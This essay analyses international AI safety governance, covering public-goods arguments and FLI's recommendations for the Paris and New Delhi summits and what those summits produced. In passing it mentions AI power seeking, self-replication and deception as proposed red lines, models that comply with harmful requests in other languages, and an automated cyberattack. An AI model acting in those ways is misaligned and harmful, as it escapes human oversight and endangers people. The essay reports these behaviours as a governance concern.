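If AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger can wait for others to act. Blomquist and colleagues reply that the lines of responsibility must stay clear and that the remedy should match the problem, so nobody should negotiate a treaty over something a company can fix by itself. That is sensible, but it does not make anyone pay for the public good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an arrangement that could. If governments required AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, the companies would in effect have to fund safety research together.

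Some safety research also makes AI more powerful, and some of it requires powerful AI. The paper calls this the "safety-capability paradox". Better understanding a model's inner workings helps people supervise it but may also help them build a more dangerous one. A government that shares such research could strengthen a rival.

The paper proposes sharing safety work that can be separated from capabilities, and passing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them selectively. It counts incident response, documentation standards, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content as separable. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. But the classification is inconsistent. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, and the conclusions describe interpretability, the main example of research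 that is hard to separate, as credibly separable. Rival governments will struggle to negotiate a distinction that the paper itself does not apply consistently.

Rivals could still share some research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors would lose little by cooperating, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. The blurred boundary between safety and capabilities also encourages "safety-washing", in which a developer presents an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety. Blomquist and colleagues want metrics that could distinguish the two, but leave their design to future research.

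Safety rules could slow the spread of AI to poorer countries that need its benefits. Developing countries had a similar fear about limits on emissions, and the UN climate convention responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some people argue that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that how the gains are distributed will matter less. The authors doubt that developing countries can accept this promise while others make the decisions. They propose providing training, sharing knowledge and including these countries in governance from the start.

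Officials at a New Delhi session in February 2026 asked for similar things, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to get help before they deploy AI on a large scale, including practice with technology companies in defending against attacks. Their comments support the weakest-link argument for sharing safety capacity, though a group that promotes AI safety organised the session.

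Public-goods theory can overlook unequal power, including who owns the technology and who gets to decide, because it starts from a market failure and treats the state's job as repairing incentives. The four-state example has this problem, since its arithmetic would be the same if one of the states had created the danger. Blomquist and colleagues cite critics who saw the problem in the supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and an account of the Paris climate talks in which powerful states weakened binding duties that mattered to smaller ones. They mention a rights-based approach as an alternative but do not develop it. Their response is essentially to call for inclusive institutions and careful trust-building, which has the same weakness as the memo's Track 2.

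### How others have used the idea since

The paper's research agenda includes the question of how far the public-good framing has led to joint action. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the use of the phrase "global public good". The phrase has become common in Chinese policy, but it usually refers to something other than AI safety.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity", and safety is the tenth of its 13 points. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". His examples were a UN resolution on helping countries to build AI capacity, several Chinese initiatives and a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He also promised developing countries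 5,000 training opportunities over five years, and access for 30 countries to a weather warning system. In economics, a training place is a private good, because only one person can take it and the provider can refuse an applicant. Here "public good" means something that a large state gives to others. Xi also called in the speech for measures to prevent loss of control, but he did not describe those as public goods.

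Other Chinese writers come closer to the Oxford usage. Liu and Xu's *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025; roughly, "China's approach to global AI safety governance") says that China is increasing its supply of "AI safety public goods". Xinhua Silk Road uses a similar phrase for the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work, which Blomquist and colleagues would class as tools.

At the UN, the emphasis has been on shared knowledge. The co-lead of the safety session at the first Global Dialogue wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Tech Policy Press) that the meeting should produce a commitment to inclusive scientific consensus-building and connect efforts that had been running separately. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that the UN's scientific panel also guide a worldwide public service that explains AI science. The service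 would be a public good in the strict sense if its material were free to everyone.

Singapore uses the term loosely in *Strengthening global AI safety*, where the hope that AI will "serve the global public good" means little more than that it should benefit people. Singapore's actions are more relevant to the theory. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI-developing countries outside the great-power rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". Singapore is not one of the leading developers, but it has organised an exercise in which experts from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested advanced models.

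Some economists doubt that the four categories fit AI models. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) argues that the theory assumes goods have stable characteristics, while language models change quickly, and proposes calling the models "quasi-public goods". This objection weakens the claim that AI itself is a public good more than it weakens the Oxford argument, which concerns the safety of the world the models operate in.

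WAICO will show how broadly the Chinese usage of "public good" can apply. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A podcast from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, discussed whether Americans would see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good. If WAICO limits its benefits to members, economists would call them club goods.

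## Bello's recommendations for the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the results

FLI advised the French government twice before the Paris summit. Bello's interim recommendations came out on 26 November 2024, and the final version on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. Both versions begin with a letter to President Macron and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and share most of their text.

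The final version adds a paragraph on the International AI Safety Report, which had just come out, and mentions the models that Chinese companies had released in January. FLI also added requests that the summits follow a regular schedule, "in view of the shortening development cycles", and adopt the two-track structure, for which it cited the Oxford memo. It still advised the United States to monitor whether companies kept their voluntary commitments, and to press them if they did not. By February, however, the new Trump administration had rescinded policies that prioritised AI safety, as Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, and had little interest in these commitments.

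Bello explained the urgency in her signed article of 31 January. She cited OpenAI's o3 model and benchmarks in abstract reasoning, programming and science, and wrote that the latest models were outperforming human experts "in many critical areas". Companies were also starting to sell agents that act on their own. The benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about experts' actual work than she implied. She was right, though, that progress was speeding up.

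### What FLI asked of Paris

Macron had said he wanted science, solutions and standards from the summit, and FLI arranged its main requests under those three words.

In its recommendations on science, FLI wanted governments to agree on how severe the risks were, above all loss of control. It proposed that independent experts hold a session on how likely loss of control was and how to prevent it. A live demonstration would show delegates a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to persuade voters. Two safety institutes, perhaps the Japanese and the British, would test the same model for the same risk and present their results together. The joint test was probably the best of these ideas, because if the institutes disagreed about the model, they would learn something about their methods that neither could easily discover alone.

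The solutions were mostly about China. FLI argued that other countries understood American research far better than Chinese research, and that leaving China out could lead to unsafe systems that affected everyone. It asked France to set aside time in the ministers' session for Chinese participants to present their work. It also suggested that Beijing share what it had learned from its own AI regulations, including its registry of algorithms.

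On standards, FLI wanted the Seoul commitments written into the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to draft. Companies would then have had a legal reason to do what they had promised voluntarily.

FLI also asked France to establish red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that governments agree to prohibit. It named five risks on which it saw an emerging consensus among Chinese and Western experts: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. Another passage lists only replication, power seeking and deception, as the factors behind loss of control. FLI did not define these terms, so a ban on deception could cover an AI system that bluffs at poker, which nobody wants to prohibit. It also did not say who would detect a violation or what would happen next. Stuart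 Russell's version, at Bello's first breakfast, would at least have required companies to prove that their systems would comply.

Some of FLI's other requests were more practical. It asked France to persuade the leading companies to accept verification by independent third parties. It also asked France to announce future hosts early, and suggested Singapore for its relative neutrality. FLI wanted a global fund for AI safety research, with a body to coordinate the work. But it addressed this request to the safety institutes and did not say how large the fund should be or which governments would pay, so the free-riding problem remained.

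### What Paris produced

A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI had sixty signatories, including China, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, has one short paragraph on trust and safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention loss of control, red lines, third-party verification or a safety research fund. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work on defining the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, aiming to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the statement before the summit, pointed out that these thresholds were missing.

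That draft is dated 30 January, and the final statement repeats it almost word for word. FLI published its final recommendations a week after the draft, when very little could still change. The interim version had a better chance of influencing the statement, but it was also late. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), France had already lowered the priority of frontier AI risks by July 2024, four months before Bello's first set of recommendations.

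*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that FLI then called on countries not to sign. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for their own reasons. The British government told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and not enough on national security. The US government gave no specific reason, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

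Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, said countries had not signed because the statement was weak. That fits Britain's explanation but not what is known of the American position. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a Times report that Washington had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. The stronger text FLI wanted might have won over Britain but would have given the Americans another reason to refuse.

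The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, and FLI had asked France to collect them well in advance and open them to scrutiny. According to the civil society tracker cited by ITU, six of the sixteen companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. No company presented its framework at the summit itself, according to CSIS. Some presented theirs at events that participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels around Paris.

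Paris did produce some new organisations. In its later timeline of the summits, FLI lists three:

- **Current AI**, a foundation for AI in the public interest
- **ROOST**, a repository of open tools for online safety
- **INESIA**, France's national AI safety institute

FLI had requested an independent foundation with a fund for small models built for specific public-interest uses, and Current AI is close to that. But France was planning a foundation anyway, and Bello's January article had put its expected funding at 2.5 billion euros over five years. ROOST has little to do with controlling advanced AI. INESIA is more relevant, because it gave France a public body for the kind of joint testing FLI had proposed.

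China also did some of what FLI wanted. It signed the statement and announced a new body as its counterpart to the safety institutes. The EU finished its Code of Practice in July 2025, but the Commission had to write one regardless of what happened in Paris.

### The dispute over the agenda

The hosts had reasons for a broader agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's aims as access to safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance. Trust in AI was one of five themes, alongside public service, work, culture and governance. In an article before the summit, Bouverot cited an International Energy Agency forecast that AI's energy use could grow tenfold by 2026, and argued for more frugal systems and new standards.

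She was also sceptical about catastrophic risk. China Daily reported that she told delegates at the opening ceremony it was time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". A government can support a wider agenda without sharing that view, since it can take loss of control seriously and still want to discuss data centres that already strain its power grid.

Some commentators welcomed the change in emphasis. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, saw a chance to marginalise existential risk permanently. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, also approved of the move away from the rhetoric of Bletchley, but in their subtitle they called Paris a missed opportunity.

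People who worried mainly about present harms also had complaints. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, supported the French idea of public-interest AI but feared that a supposed arms race would subordinate it to a few companies. They objected that the summit too often treated AI as a tool for sustainability and overlooked AI's own strain on the climate. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms.

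Signatories promised little on safety, and little on fairness or the environment either, while Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had removed almost all discussion of risk and relegated the International AI Safety Report to a back room, and that discussion of current harms was muted too.

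His remedy differed from FLI's. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back to Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would dilute the work on all of them. He wanted separate channels for the security of the most advanced models, starting with Britain and the United States and later adding allies. He argued that the Americans might accept something that narrow because it would not burden the rest of the economy.

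The Paris summit supports his diagnosis. But FLI valued the summits as the only place where all the major governments, including China, discussed AI safety, and a channel that starts with Washington and its allies would not offer that. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could bring them together. FLI wanted Singapore to host a summit for much the same reason.

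### Safety as national autonomy

FLI had changed its approach by the New Delhi summit. In recommendations published on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened, it wrote that "AI safety governance and strategic autonomy are inseparable". FLI argued that safety would help India and other developing countries gain the control over their own technology that they already wanted, and it did not press India to restore the Bletchley agenda.

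FLI argued that most countries depend on AI systems built by foreign companies. Somebody could misuse those systems to make a bioweapon or manipulate a population, and a government that cannot test them has to trust the developer or a foreign institute. FLI therefore wanted every country to be able to audit, evaluate and govern the AI used within its borders, wherever it came from. It recommended that countries without a safety institute at least name a national contact point to receive warnings.

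This idea was partly present in the Paris recommendations, which advised countries with less developed infrastructure to build up their own safety research. It became central in the New Delhi recommendations, which no longer included the red lines or the two tracks.

FLI expected the summit to launch a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation, led by the Digital Futures Lab. In FLI's view, the existing network of safety institutes concentrated on richer countries. The new network could test models in languages and settings that Western developers neglect, and its members would rely less on foreign assessments. Such a network suits dangers that vary from place to place. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language, and local testers are most likely to notice.

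It is harder to see how a poorer country could audit an advanced model for extreme risks. Its testers could use the public version, but a thorough evaluation may require access before release, which only the developer can grant. FLI argued that emerging economies could use their collective market power to demand safety documentation and testing before a model goes on sale. India has 900 million consumers, by its count. FLI also wanted these countries to outlaw legal personhood for AI, so that companies could not pass responsibility to their systems.

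This could work if companies would rather comply than lose the market. But the same governments want those companies to invest. FLI itself expected commitments to AI infrastructure in India to double at the summit, from 70 to 140 billion dollars. A country competing for data centres will hesitate to threaten their owners, and if it does threaten them, a neighbour may offer easier terms.

The most ambitious proposal was a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory that a group of states would govern. FLI expected the New Delhi summit to turn the idea into a plan of action, and it attached conditions. Researchers would need to be able to evaluate AI for safety before they got computing power and models. The laboratory would need physical and digital security that outsiders could audit, to keep dangerous capabilities from leaking. The Global South should share in ownership and governance as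 well as having access.

The last two conditions are in tension. CERN's physicists can publish nearly everything, but a laboratory with advanced AI models would have to withhold some of its work from some of its owners. FLI acknowledged that geopolitical divisions were a real obstacle to full sharing and recommended a frank discussion. There was also competition, since the president of the European Commission had promoted a European version in her Paris speech.

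FLI's recommendations for India were milder than what one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, said at the summit. In a session summarised by Digital Watch, he said the most pressing danger was the race among the leading laboratories towards superintelligence, and called for a slowdown. FLI mentions in its recommendations that the companies aim to automate AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow that work. Audits in Nairobi or Jakarta would do little to address what happens inside a Californian laboratory before release.

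### What New Delhi adopted

Governments adopted a declaration in New Delhi, and this time the United States endorsed it. That was a diplomatic improvement on Paris, but it did not bring back the Bletchley agenda.

The Carnegie Endowment's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes a summit that gave priority to questions earlier summits had neglected: how AI can reach the poorest users, who controls the resources needed to build it, and how rules can serve developing countries and not only the leading developers. FLI's appeal to autonomy suited the last two questions, but its concern with loss of control had no obvious place among the three.

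The AI Now Institute (2026) was already wary before the summit, noting that the official promise to "give voice to the Global South" also served India's long pursuit of economic and diplomatic leadership. Afterwards, BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* mocked an attempt to measure responsible AI by a world record that a chip manufacturer had sponsored. The writer heard people ask in the corridors, but not on stage, who holds an AI company accountable when its mental health chatbot gets something wrong. FLI wanted countries to demand that kind of accountability, among other things, so its new framing had not overcome the problem it met in Paris. The host could adopt the language of sovereignty and leave out the demands on companies.

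### Would more frequent summits help?

FLI also told India that annual summits might not be enough. It wanted a "regular shorter cadence" because AI was advancing quickly, but it did not propose an interval.

Its main evidence was the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. FLI wrote that this length doubles roughly every seven months, a figure from a March 2025 report by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, the length grows about 3.3-fold between summits held a year apart and 1.8-fold between summits held six months apart.

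The seven-month doubling time was probably already too long an estimate. FLI also reported that the length of tasks agents could complete had grown from under 10 minutes to about 55 minutes within a year. That is at least a 5.5-fold increase, which implies a doubling time of less than five months. At that rate, task length would grow about 2.3-fold even between half-yearly summits. Governments would have to meet roughly every eight months to keep growth between summits down to the 3.3-fold that a seven-month doubling time gives in a year. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

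These numbers support FLI's claim that a lot can change in a year. They do not establish how often summits should be held, because any fixed interval becomes too long if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Governments also cannot speed up negotiations to match the pace of model improvement.

The Oxford memo had preferred annual summits with an interim meeting. That is compatible with FLI's request if the interim meeting counts towards more frequent meetings. AI Safety Connect, which organised the session where Tallinn spoke and has FLI among its sponsors, already follows a similar schedule. It meets at every summit and again at the UN General Assembly because its founder wants "a faster tempo", but as a non-governmental group it cannot make promises on behalf of states.

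The frequency of summits matters most when there is a promise to check or an emergency to discuss. The Seoul deadline led some companies to publish frameworks, and more deadlines might have led them to do more. But governments also had a deadline in Paris, for their risk thresholds, and they let it pass without comment. An earlier summit with the same host and agenda would probably have gone the same way. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had achieved so little.

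Even two summits a year are too infrequent for emergencies. Anthropic disclosed the largely automated cyberattack in November 2025, and FLI wanted senior officials to receive a closed-door briefing on it in New Delhi, three months later. FLI also recommended national contact points, which could have passed on a warning within days. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, told the AI Safety Connect session that shared reporting of AI incidents was the most important piece of safety infrastructure to build now.

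Governments have since moved further from FLI's request. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that Ireland and Saudi Arabia would hold separate AI summits in 2026, probably with a regional focus. The next summit in the main series will be in Geneva in June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. In that time, the tasks AI systems can complete would become almost five times longer at METR's old rate, and nearly ten times longer at the rate implied by FLI's figures.
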